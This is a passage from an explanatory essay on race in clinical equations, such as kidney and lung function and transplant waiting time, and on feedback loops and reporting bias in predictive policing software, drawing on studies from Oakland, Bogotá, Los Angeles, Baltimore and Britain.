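A lower estimate can help a patient by leading to treatment or harm them by ruling treatment out. Shrestha and colleagues cite, among the benefits, a prediction that under the 2021 equation more than 400,000 Black adults in the United States would be newly diagnosed with chronic kidney disease and more than 500,000 would move to a more advanced stage. Some of those diagnoses will be wrong, because the equation tends to underestimate Black patients' kidney function.

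How many people change category depends on how many are close to a cut-off. In a study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam (Mensah, 2026, *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*), switching from the 2009 equation lowered estimates by 9 to 10 points among participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese descent. Mensah points out that a shift of this size doesn't matter at an estimate of 85 but can be decisive near 60. The share with an estimate below 60 rose from 1.4 to 2.9 percent in the Ghanaian group and from 1.3 to 2.3 percent in the African Surinamese group, and fell from 1.2 to 0.8 percent among everyone else. Predicted heart risk hardly changed, but the participants were 44 on average and few had poor kidney function.

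Mensah also cites evidence that Black and other patients with the same estimate have different risks of later kidney failure and death, and that the 2021 creatinine equation narrows this difference while equations with cystatin C preserve it. A likely reason is that a Black patient with an estimate of 45 from the creatinine equation typically has a slightly higher true filtration rate than a White patient with the same estimate, which offsets some of the Black patient's extra risk. An equation can therefore estimate filtration less accurately and still indicate the risk of kidney failure more equally across groups.

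A lower estimate can harm cancer patients, because doctors often require a GFR of at least 60 before giving cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. A 2024 *Annals of Internal Medicine* review of 63 studies found that removing race from the formula appeared to reduce Black patients' access to chemotherapy and eligibility for clinical trials, and to affect drug doses, according to Medical Xpress' *Friend or foe* (2024). The review grew out of a report for AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, which warned that some patients might inappropriately lose medication or trial places.

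In *Race-free renal function estimation equations and potential impact on Black patients*, Schmeusser, Palacios and colleagues (2023) estimated how removing race from the formula would affect eligibility for trials. They recalculated kidney function for 459 Black patients who had all or part of a kidney removed at one hospital. Without the race term in CKD-EPI, the median estimate fell from 76 to 66. Depending on the equation, another 13 to 22 percent of the patients fell below a trial cut-off of 60, and another 2 to 3 percent fell below a cut-off of 30.

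The main evidence on drug doses is *Effect of removing race from glomerular filtration rate-estimating equations* (2021), a study of people who had taken part in early-stage trials at the US National Cancer Institute. The ASCO Post reports that removing the race term from the CKD-EPI formula changed the recommended dose for 1 to 18 percent of patients, depending on the drug. The researchers warned that this could leave Black patients with cancer undertreated.

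Both studies deleted the multiplier from older equations, which lowers estimates for Black patients more than the 2021 refit does, so they probably overstate the effect of the change hospitals actually made. They also recalculated estimates from old records and did not observe doctors treating patients. A lower dose is not always harmful, because a dose based on an inflated estimate can be toxic. But the 2021 equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients, so it will probably rule out some who could safely take the drug.

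*Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical patient who has bladder cancer. The 2021 creatinine equation puts the patient's GFR below 60, which rules out cisplatin, but direct measurement and the equation that adds cystatin C both put it above 60. The international guidelines reviewed in the paper recommend the combined estimate when creatinine alone is less accurate and the result will affect treatment.

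### Referrals to specialists

Lower estimates should also send more Black patients to kidney specialists, and earlier. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) describes a test of this at Stanford Health Care, which adopted the 2021 equation on December 1, 2021. Cusick, Chertow and colleagues used the records of 574,194 adults from January 2019 to September 2023 to compare quarterly referrals and visits before and after the switch. The new equation moved Black patients into more severe stages of disease, as expected, but rates of referral and specialist visits did not change meaningfully.

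The result comes from a single health system where 5 percent of the patients were Black and the average age was 48, so relatively few patients can have been near a cut-off, and a small effect on them could be hard to detect. Still, a slight change in the estimate may do little, because doctors weigh many facts when deciding on referrals, and a patient must then get an appointment and attend it. The transplant list is different because its rules attach a fixed consequence to an estimate of 20.

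### Giving back lost waiting time

Changing the equation could not help Black patients who had already joined the transplant list late. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, required the race-free calculation from July 2022 and then tried to repair the effects of the old formula. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that, from January 5, 2023, hospitals had to review their lists and backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formula had disadvantaged.

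Obayemi and colleagues describe how staff searched each candidate's records for the earliest date on which the estimate was above 20 with the race term but at or below 20 without it. Laboratories had often printed both figures on the same report, and staff could use the lower one or recalculate it with a race-free equation. The hospital sent the evidence to the organisation that manages the list, which moved the start of the candidate's waiting time back to that date.

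Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy in *Wait Time Modifications for Black Transplant Candidates Affected by Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. As HCPLive reports, they studied 181,314 adults active on the list, including 56,344 Black candidates. Of these, 21,119 received credit, totaling 51,061 years. The median credit was 1.7 years, but the average was 2.4 because a few candidates gained far more than the rest.

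In an interrupted time series analysis, the researchers estimated the trend in transplant rates before January 2023, then checked whether the rate jumped when the policy began and whether the trend changed afterwards. Among Black candidates, the rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95 percent confidence interval, 3.5 to 7.0). It then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. Other candidates' rates declined at the same pace, so the relative gain for Black candidates lasted.

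This design can't rule out some other change that began in the same month and affected only Black candidates, but no obvious one exists. It is harder to tell who, if anyone, lost out, since the policy moved people up a queue without adding any kidneys. The estimated change for other candidates was small and not statistically significant, with an interval from 1.8 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings to 0.7 more. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that L. Ebony Boulware, a physician at Wake Forest University who was not involved in the study, told the journal's readers that the findings suggest no harm to people of other races.

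A rough calculation supports her only in part. There were about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate, so if every additional transplant for a Black candidate would otherwise have gone to another candidate, the other candidates' transplant rate would have dropped by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The interval excludes a drop that large but not a smaller one, so some displacement may well have occurred. Anyone who thinks the old formula wrongly put Black candidates behind others would regard such displacement as a correction.

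Many Black candidates got no waiting time back. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that the list manager had identified 274 candidates for review, of whom 109 received time back. Another 104 had no suitable laboratory result in the hospital's records, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Patients often have blood tests at clinics or emergency departments whose records the transplant hospital cannot see. Some people never had an early test because they learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. Although the rule was the same for everyone, the correction was therefore least able to help people who had received the least medical care.

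### The case for deleting race, and the case against

The kidney equation was one of many medical formulas that used race. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones listed examples from cardiology, obstetrics, cancer care and other fields, and argued that many of them could direct attention and resources towards White patients. They did not rule out using race, but wanted developers to ask whether a plausible causal mechanism justified the adjustment and whether it would relieve or worsen existing inequalities. Another argument against race terms is that they encourage doctors to treat a social category as a biological one.

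Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* that deleting race would harm patients of every race. He assumes a doctor who wants the best result for each patient and has accurate estimates of risk. Extra information can't make such a doctor's best decision worse, because the doctor can ignore it. Suppose that two equally large groups look identical on every other measure, that one has a 2 percent risk of a disease and the other 1 percent, and that a test is worthwhile above 1.5 percent. A doctor who knows which group each patient belongs to will test only the first group. Without that information, the doctor sees a risk of 1.5 percent for everyone and must make the same choice for both groups, which is wrong for half the patients.

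Manski's argument does not depend on whether race is biological or social. He compares race with family history, which helps predict breast cancer through some mixture of shared genes and shared surroundings. Doctors use family history without knowing the proportions, so he rejects the demand for a causal mechanism. He asks why omitting race should be worth a loss in the quality of care when nobody proposes to omit comparable facts about patients.

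The diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, in which a race-blind model recommended against a worthwhile test for many Asian patients, fits this argument well. But the size of the harm matters as well as its direction. If finding a case is worth 1 and the test costs 0.015, testing somebody with a 2 percent risk yields a net gain of 0.005. For somebody with a 10 percent risk, the gain is 0.085, or 17 times as much, and a model without race would seldom miss that person. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found this pattern in US data. Most people received the same recommendation whether or not the model included race, and most of those whose recommendation changed were close calls. Including race made the predictions clearly more accurate but added little practical benefit.

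That weakens Manski's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because a small harm remains, and it could be larger for a disease where the groups differ more or where few other facts predict risk. His conclusion also depends on three assumptions that don't always hold in kidney care. The first is that one patient's care does not affect another's, which is false when patients compete for organs. The second is that the estimates are accurate, but the old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function even with race included. The third is that doctors can act on the best estimate for each patient, but transplant rules, drug labels and trial protocols impose fixed cut-offs.

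Evidence from other formulas is mixed. In *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) reviewed 17 studies of 18 algorithms, 14 of which did not use race. Thirteen algorithms were associated with continuing or worse disparities. Several of the algorithms without race were illness severity scores that hospitals might have used to ration care in an emergency. These scores overestimated Black patients' risk of dying, which could have pushed them down the list for a ventilator. Three studies of algorithms that included race found that disparities shrank. These counts do not show that including race usually helps, because researchers tend to study algorithms they already suspect, and the review discussed the kidney and lung formulas separately.

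In cancer screening, the *Annals* review found that adding race to a prostate cancer algorithm reduced excessive testing of Black men, who had been having unnecessary biopsies. It also found that removing race from a lung cancer algorithm improved access to screening for Hispanic and Asian Americans but worsened it for Black Americans. Developers got better results for all groups by keeping race in the model but not refusing anyone screening solely because of a low life expectancy linked to race.

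### Lung function

Doctors measure lung function with a spirometer, which records how much air a person can blow out, including the volume in the first second, called FEV1. They compare the result with the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. From 2005, American and European professional societies recommended separate expected values by race. On average, Black people have lower readings than White people of the same height, so their expected values were lower, and the same reading looked more normal in a Black patient than in a White one.

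In 2022 researchers produced a single set of expected values, called GLI-Global, by weighting the data so that four racial groups counted equally. Both societies now recommend it for everyone. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows that this average implicitly assumes how much of the gap between groups comes from harm. Suppose the old equations expected 3.5 litres from a White patient and 3.0 from a Black patient of the same age, sex and height, and the new one expects 3.31 from both. The new figure is 62 percent of the way from the Black value to the White one. It would be the right standard for the Black patient if 62 percent of the gap came from harmful surroundings, such as pollution and dangerous work, and the rest reflected healthy variation.

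Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated figures of 62 percent for Black adults and 39 percent for Asian adults in a US survey. They compare these with a 2025 study, led by Adibi, which attributed 26.3 percent of the gap between Black and White adults, and 6.6 percent of the gap between Asian and White adults, to social and environmental causes. If that study is right, GLI-Global overcorrects. But a survey cannot capture every harmful exposure over a lifetime, so the true shares may be higher. The race-specific equations also rested on an assumption, that none of the gap came from harmful exposure.

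Removing race from the equations also made average scores differ by race. The old equations compared a patient's reading with the value expected for that patient's own racial group, so average scores were about equal across groups. The new equations use a single expected value for all groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe the result as race-neutral equations that produce race-aware scores. This may be desirable for medical care. Several studies found that a given volume of air carries about the same risk of death for Black and White patients, which supports using one standard for both.

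Such studies need careful reading, because an equation can predict deaths well without describing healthy lungs correctly. Adibi and Sadatsafavi showed this with a deliberately bad equation that expects the same FEV1 from everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. They measured how well each equation's scores separated people who died within ten years from those who survived, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.604 for the race-specific equation, 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.787 for the bad equation. The bad equation probably did best because lung volume falls with age, so a score that doesn't adjust for age partly reflects how old someone is.

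As with kidneys, the effects of removing race from lung function formulas depend on how the results are used. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates of these effects. Asian and Black candidates for a lung transplant would wait 4.3 days less, and Hispanic and White candidates 1.1 days more. Twice as many Black adults would qualify for disability compensation, while the number of White adults who qualify would fall by a quarter. But more Black applicants would fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting. In a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, removing the race adjustment reduced the share of Black patients they would refer for lung cancer surgery from 79 to 53 percent. Employment was one of the original reasons for adjusting for race. A 1978 US rule on cotton dust required the adjustment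 so that employers would not reject Black applicants because of lower readings.

Two medical societies kept race in their calculators, for the risks of chest surgery and of fractures from osteoporosis, because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much for underserved groups. Patients may be more willing to accept race in a formula than the debate among doctors suggests. Manski wrote in 2022 that he knew of no research on how many Americans objected to it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi have since helped to survey 994 adults in 43 countries, of whom 75.3 percent were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a clinical calculator and 47.1 percent with a postcode. Only 12.8 percent said race should never play a part in clinical decisions. However, a formula cannot use race accurately for someone it puts in the wrong group, and between 22 and 43 percent of respondents, depending on the formula, did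 not see themselves in its racial categories.

### Hiding criminal records from employers

Removing information can also backfire when a person makes the decision and guesses at what is missing. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Black Americans are more likely to have a record, so the laws' supporters expected them to benefit. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers who had to remove the question, White applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more after it. Employers seem to have used race as a proxy for the missing record. Doleac and Hansen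 (2020) reported that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by about 3 percentage points. But after correcting errors in the dates and places of the laws, Burton and Wasser (2024) found that this result held in one national survey and disappeared in a much larger one. Craigie (2020) found that the laws helped people with convictions get public-sector jobs, with no sign of discrimination against young minority men. The experiment remains good evidence that some employers called back fewer Black applicants, but it is still unsettled whether the laws reduced Black employment overall.

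## Crime prediction that learns from its own patrols

Software that predicts crime can affect its own data, because police officers go where it directs them and record the offences they find there. A kidney equation has no such effect on the blood tests that researchers will use to fit the next one. The feedback loop in policing runs through the records, so it can occur even if the patrols change nobody's behaviour. Lending is different because a loan can change the borrower's finances.

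### Forecasting crime like earthquakes

Place-based crime prediction divides a city into small squares and ranks them by how much crime is expected in each on the next day or shift. Officers then patrol the top-ranked squares. The best-known American product, PredPol, used only the type, place and time of past crimes. According to The Markup (2021), the company said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other predictive policing models.

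PredPol's method comes from seismology. A burglary, like an earthquake, tends to have aftershocks nearby, because burglars return to streets where they have succeeded. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected crime rate λ in square r at time t:

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

μ_r is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over all past incidents in the square, which occurred at times t_i. Each incident raises the expected rate, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. On average, each incident triggers θ further incidents. Suppose a square normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. One day after a burglary, the formula adds 0.027 to the background rate, which more than doubles it. After 30 days, it adds only 0.0015.

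The formula treats all records alike, regardless of how the police learned of the incidents. Ensign and colleagues distinguish reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. Burglary victims usually call the police. Drug possession has no victim to call, so it tends to enter the records when an officer stops and searches someone. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends officers.

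### Drug records in Oakland

To find out how far police records misrepresent crime, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac built one for drug use in Oakland, California. They combined a simulated population that matched the city's demographic make-up with a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but arrests were not. In police records from 2010, two largely non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

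Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland records for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and to people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although the three groups used drugs at similar rates. The algorithm reproduced the pattern in the records even without feedback from its own patrols, and Lum and Isaac concluded that it was "predicting future policing, not future crime".

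To test for a feedback loop, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and added those extra incidents to the next day's data. The predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted squares moved steadily further apart than they did without the extra incidents.

This was a demonstration on paper. Oakland's police had turned the software down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, which also reports that PredPol left out arrests and drug offences because of the risk of bias. Lum answered such objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, a group that analyses data on human rights abuses. She wrote that the Oakland records included drug incidents that led to no arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys gave them data to compare it with. Her main reply was that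 any police data will reflect uneven policing or reporting, and that an algorithm will at best leave this bias unchanged.

That reply works for the first result but less well for the second. Biased records will produce biased predictions for any type of crime. But the loop depends on extra patrols producing extra records, and an officer on patrol is much more likely to discover cannabis possession than a burglary.

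### Drawing balls from an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to a problem they could solve exactly. In their model, a police station has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each morning the station draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the station adds another ball of that colour. The mix of colours is the station's estimate of where crime happens and also determines where the officer goes. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

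The model is generous to the software. The officer has no prejudices and finds crime at its true rate in either area.

Suppose crime is equally common in A and B, but 60 percent of the balls are red. The officer spends about 60 percent of days in A, and so finds about 60 percent of crimes there. On average, new balls arrive in the same proportions as those already in the urn, so nothing pushes the split towards the correct 50–50. Chance can move the split a long way at the start, when each new ball changes it noticeably, but later it settles.

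The final share of patrols in A follows a Beta(n_r, n_b) distribution, where n_r and n_b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. If the urn begins with one of each, every final split is equally likely. If it begins with six red and four black, the final share averages 60 percent, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A longer history makes an old imbalance harder to shift, so if the urn begins with 600 red and 400 black, the final share will nearly always be within about three points of 60 percent.

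The outcome is worse when crime rates differ. Suppose each visit finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. The correct share for B is 11/21, or about 52 percent. Ensign and colleagues proved that all patrols will eventually go to B, whatever balls the urn contains at the start, as long as it has some of each colour. When n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls, the probability that the next new ball belongs to B is

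0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

This is always higher than B's current share of the balls, so B's share tends to rise until it reaches 100 percent. B gets more patrols because its crime rate is slightly higher, and those patrols then find more of its crime.

How fast patrols shift to B depends on how quickly the system discards old records. If a station divides patrols equally at first, then retrains the system each month on the previous month's records alone, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 each month, and B gets about 92 percent of patrols after 25 months. But if the station keeps every record, starts with 100 records from each area, and makes one visit a day, B's share would take roughly 370 years to reach 60 percent. So when crime rates are this close, all patrols end up in B only in the very long run, unless old records drop out of the data.

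Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with numbers from Oakland. They took the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents and started the urn with 609 balls for the first and 379 for the second. Using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use, they set the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area should receive 56.7 percent of patrols. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the first area.

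Reports from residents make the error much smaller. They arrive from both areas every day, wherever the officer is, so they keep adding balls of both colours to the urn. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered incidents equal weight, the urn still settled on the wrong split. Their equation gives a long-run share of about 60 percent for the first Oakland area, which is three percentage points too high, compared with 43 without the reports. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas.

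PredPol's own algorithm behaved less predictably than the urn. In year-long simulations where it trained on the previous 180 days, its split of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. Adding many reported incidents did not seem to fix this.

### Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. When the officer discovers a crime, the station draws a second ball from the urn, and adds a ball for the crime only if the second ball differs in colour from the first. If 90 percent of the balls are red, the station discards 90 percent of the incidents discovered in A and 10 percent of those discovered in B.

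The table shows the effect over 10,000 visits if patrols stay split 90/10 and the true crime rates are again 10 and 11 percent.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents discovered | 900 | 110 |
| Chance of keeping each incident | 10% | 90% |
| Incidents kept | 90 | 99 |

The raw records make A look more than eight times as dangerous as B. The remaining records are in the correct ratio, 10 to 11.

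The method discards more than four-fifths of the data in this example. Reweighting would avoid that by dividing each area's count by its share of visits, which gives 900/0.9 = 1,000 for A and 110/0.1 = 1,100 for B, the same ratio. Survey statisticians have long used this technique when some people are more likely to be sampled than others. The estimate for B is still less certain, because it comes from only 110 incidents.

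With the correction, the Oakland urn moved towards the right split, and PredPol's predictions, though still noisy, fluctuated around that split. Because the correction changes only the data that go into the software, a police force could apply it without knowing how the software works. When the data also include residents' reports, the station filters only the incidents that patrols discover and keeps all the reports.

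For the correction to work in practice, several conditions have to hold. Police must record how each incident came to their attention. Officers must also visit every area sometimes, because no weighting can recover incidents from a place where nobody looked. A system that picks only the top 20 squares may never send anyone to most of the city. Finally, a visit must be equally likely to uncover a given crime in every area. If officers search people more aggressively in A, the correction will count the extra incidents they find as extra crime.

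The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent burglaries, heavily patrolled areas will produce fewer records, and the next predictions will send fewer officers there. This would work against the runaway loop.

Finally, the correction assumes that residents' reports are accurate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that their solution may fail without it.

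### Crimes that victims don't report

Victims report some kinds of crime more often than others, which is a problem for PredPol's defenders. They argued that the research on feedback loops was irrelevant because the software relied on victims' reports. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a 2018 national survey in the United States in which victims had reported 63 percent of robberies but only 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. To study how differences in reporting between places affect predictions, the researchers used a survey from Bogotá, Colombia, that was detailed enough to compare parts of the city.

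The city's chamber of commerce had surveyed about 10,000 residents on whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Across 19 districts, the share who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 percent, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, 18 percent, and the lowest reporting rate, 13 percent. In the Kennedy district, 13 percent of people were victims, and 28 percent of victims reported the crime. For every 1,000 residents, Usaquén therefore had 180 victims and about 23 reports, while Kennedy had 130 victims and about 36 reports. Police who relied on reports would think Kennedy was more dangerous.

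Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime that matched these rates and trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of it. Each day the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime. When it had data on all crimes, it picked about the right number of squares in every district. When it had only reported crimes, it picked 20.4 percent of the correct number in Usaquén and 126.1 percent in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims report crimes, needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to qualify as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar disparities.

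Patrols in this simulation didn't add records, so there was no feedback loop. The correction for discovered incidents would have had nothing to discard, and the bias would have remained.

Akpinar and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. They used the exact rates, which police would rarely have. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but often put them in the wrong squares. Usaquén's reporting rate is 0.13, so dividing by it multiplies every prediction there by about 7.7. A square where a few more victims than usual happened to call the police then looks far more dangerous than the square next to it. Fixing this would take separate surveys of hundreds of very small areas.

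It is also hard to guess who is harmed by uneven reporting. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults by Black people on Black people, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. Poorer neighbourhoods did not consistently report less crime. A police force that raised its predictions in Black or poor areas to correct for assumed low reporting could make the error worse.

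*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas to find districts whose reports seem unusual. An auditor can use the results to decide where to look, but a difference does not prove that crimes are missing from the records, or show how many.

### A field trial in Los Angeles

The best evidence from real patrols comes from Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used data from a randomised trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, and patrolled them when they had time. An algorithm of the PredPol type picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the other days. The officers did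 not know who or what had picked them. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, all crimes that victims usually report.

The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were also about the same, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days.

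| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better predictions. The algorithm's boxes had two to three times as many reported crimes, so arrests per crime were no higher, and in Foothill they were significantly lower.

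This is evidence against the claim that such software must make arrests more racially unequal. But the test compared the software with analysts who were also choosing crime hot spots, so it does not show how either method compares with ordinary patrols. If the analysts' maps were biased, an equally biased algorithm would have passed. The test was also weak inside the boxes, where arrest numbers were small. Inside Southwest's boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at six.

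The trial did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues think these are unlikely to have risen when arrests did not, but they had no data to check. The study also could not show whether police were already arresting Black and Latino people out of proportion to their offending.

This design would have made a feedback loop difficult to detect. The two methods alternated within the same division, so any records created by one day's patrols were available for the next day's map, whichever method produced it. Loops also take time to develop, and no division took part for more than about eight months. Akpinar and colleagues note that the researchers had ties to PredPol, though the researchers themselves warn in their paper that "pessimism may be warranted" if police apply such methods to arrests or to crimes where officers have more discretion.

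Trials of whether prediction reduces crime have had mixed results. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant reduction, and one in Pittsburgh where serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in short-lived hot spots. Officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. Patrols like these add almost nothing to the crime records, so they contribute very little to a feedback loop.

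### Prediction against ordinary hot-spot policing in Baltimore

Long before PredPol, police forces usually chose where to patrol from maps of recent crime, so a fair test has to compare prediction with those maps. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They used Baltimore's actual crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in the city, starting on January 1, 2019.

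The study compared PredPol's algorithm with kernel density estimation, a standard method of hot-spot mapping that turns each past crime into a small bump on the map and adds the bumps together. One version of kernel density estimation used the last month of crimes, as hot-spot policing often does, and another used a longer history. Each day the simulation placed officers according to the method being tested. An officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers had a 75 percent chance. The simulation then added the detected crimes to the next day's data.

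Semsar and colleagues ran eight versions of this simulation, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from residents, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight versions. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five versions when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime.

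But PredPol also tended to get worse faster. Inequality between individual neighbourhoods increased over the 300 days in all eight versions with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in only three with the longer-history map. By the last day, the longer-history map was the most accurate in six versions. PredPol's lead over hot-spot policing might therefore disappear with longer use, though nobody has run the simulation long enough to find out. The pattern fits the urn model, in which a system that gives more weight to recent records changes course more quickly.

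The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, most versions shifted patrols towards White neighbourhoods over time, and places such as Mount Vernon and Canton received a larger share of police than of crime. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. In some versions the racial gap shrank for a while, because the software at first sent more police to one group's neighbourhoods and then gradually shifted them towards the other's. In a short trial, that could look like a lasting improvement.

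These results depend on strong assumptions. Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, and gave every neighbourhood the same 40 percent reporting rate. If Baltimore's records already reflect uneven policing or reporting, the simulation's "true" crime rates are wrong, and so are its measures of who received too many police. The simulation also assumed that patrols do not deter crime. It is therefore better evidence of how the methods behave over time than of which Baltimore neighbourhoods have too many officers.

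### The British dispute over a ban

In Britain the argument is about whether police should use these systems at all. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, concluded that the systems breach the country's human rights obligations and called for a ban. Amnesty counted at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, that had used crime prediction tools, including 32 that had used them to predict where crime would occur and 11 that had used them to assess individuals.

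Amnesty's central argument is that predictive policing creates a feedback loop, starting from stop-and-search records and police intelligence that over-represent Black people and deprived areas. The urn model fits this loop better than it fit burglary prediction in Los Angeles, because officers create stop-and-search records themselves. The loop is weaker if a force maps only crimes that victims report.

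The figures Amnesty cites show a large racial disparity in stops, but not that software increased it. In the year to March 2023, police stopped and searched 24.5 of every 1,000 Black people and 5.9 of every 1,000 white people, a ratio of about four to one. In the West Midlands, where police used maps to predict knife crime, the 2024 figures were 10.3 and 2.3, a ratio of about 4.5. In Essex, which also used prediction, Black people were almost three times as likely as white people to be stopped, a lower ratio than the national one. Most forces use some form of prediction, so the national figure is not a reliable baseline for policing without it. To separate the software's effect from older habits, researchers would need data from before and after each force adopted it, or a trial like the one in Los Angeles that also counted stops.

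Amnesty also reports that the West Midlands system was wrong eight times out of ten. If that means 80 percent of the places it flagged had no knife crime in the predicted period, its false discovery rate was high, but the flagged places could still have been much more dangerous than average. Serious violence is rare, so even a useful forecast of where it will happen will usually be wrong. A wrong forecast does residents little harm if a patrol only walks past, but much more if officers search them.

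The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on "areas with the most reported crime", according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. The council called hot-spot patrols an effective deterrent. It also acknowledged the harm that stop and search can do, particularly to Black people, and pointed to a national plan requiring forces to explain or reform any racial disparity in their use of police powers. The Bogotá study shows why reported crime is a less neutral basis for patrols than the council suggests.

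A House of Lords committee warned in 2022 that crime prediction could create a "vicious circle", but the government largely rejected its findings, saying there were already enough checks. The European Union has since banned some systems that predict whether an individual will offend, though the ban does not cover predictions about places.

In June 2025 Siân Berry, a Green MP, argued in the House of Commons for an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have prohibited police from using automated decisions, profiling or AI to assess the risk that people or groups will commit crimes. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* reports that eight other MPs sponsored it. The amendment also mentioned profiling based on a person's location, but it is unclear whether this would cover a map based only on burglary reports.

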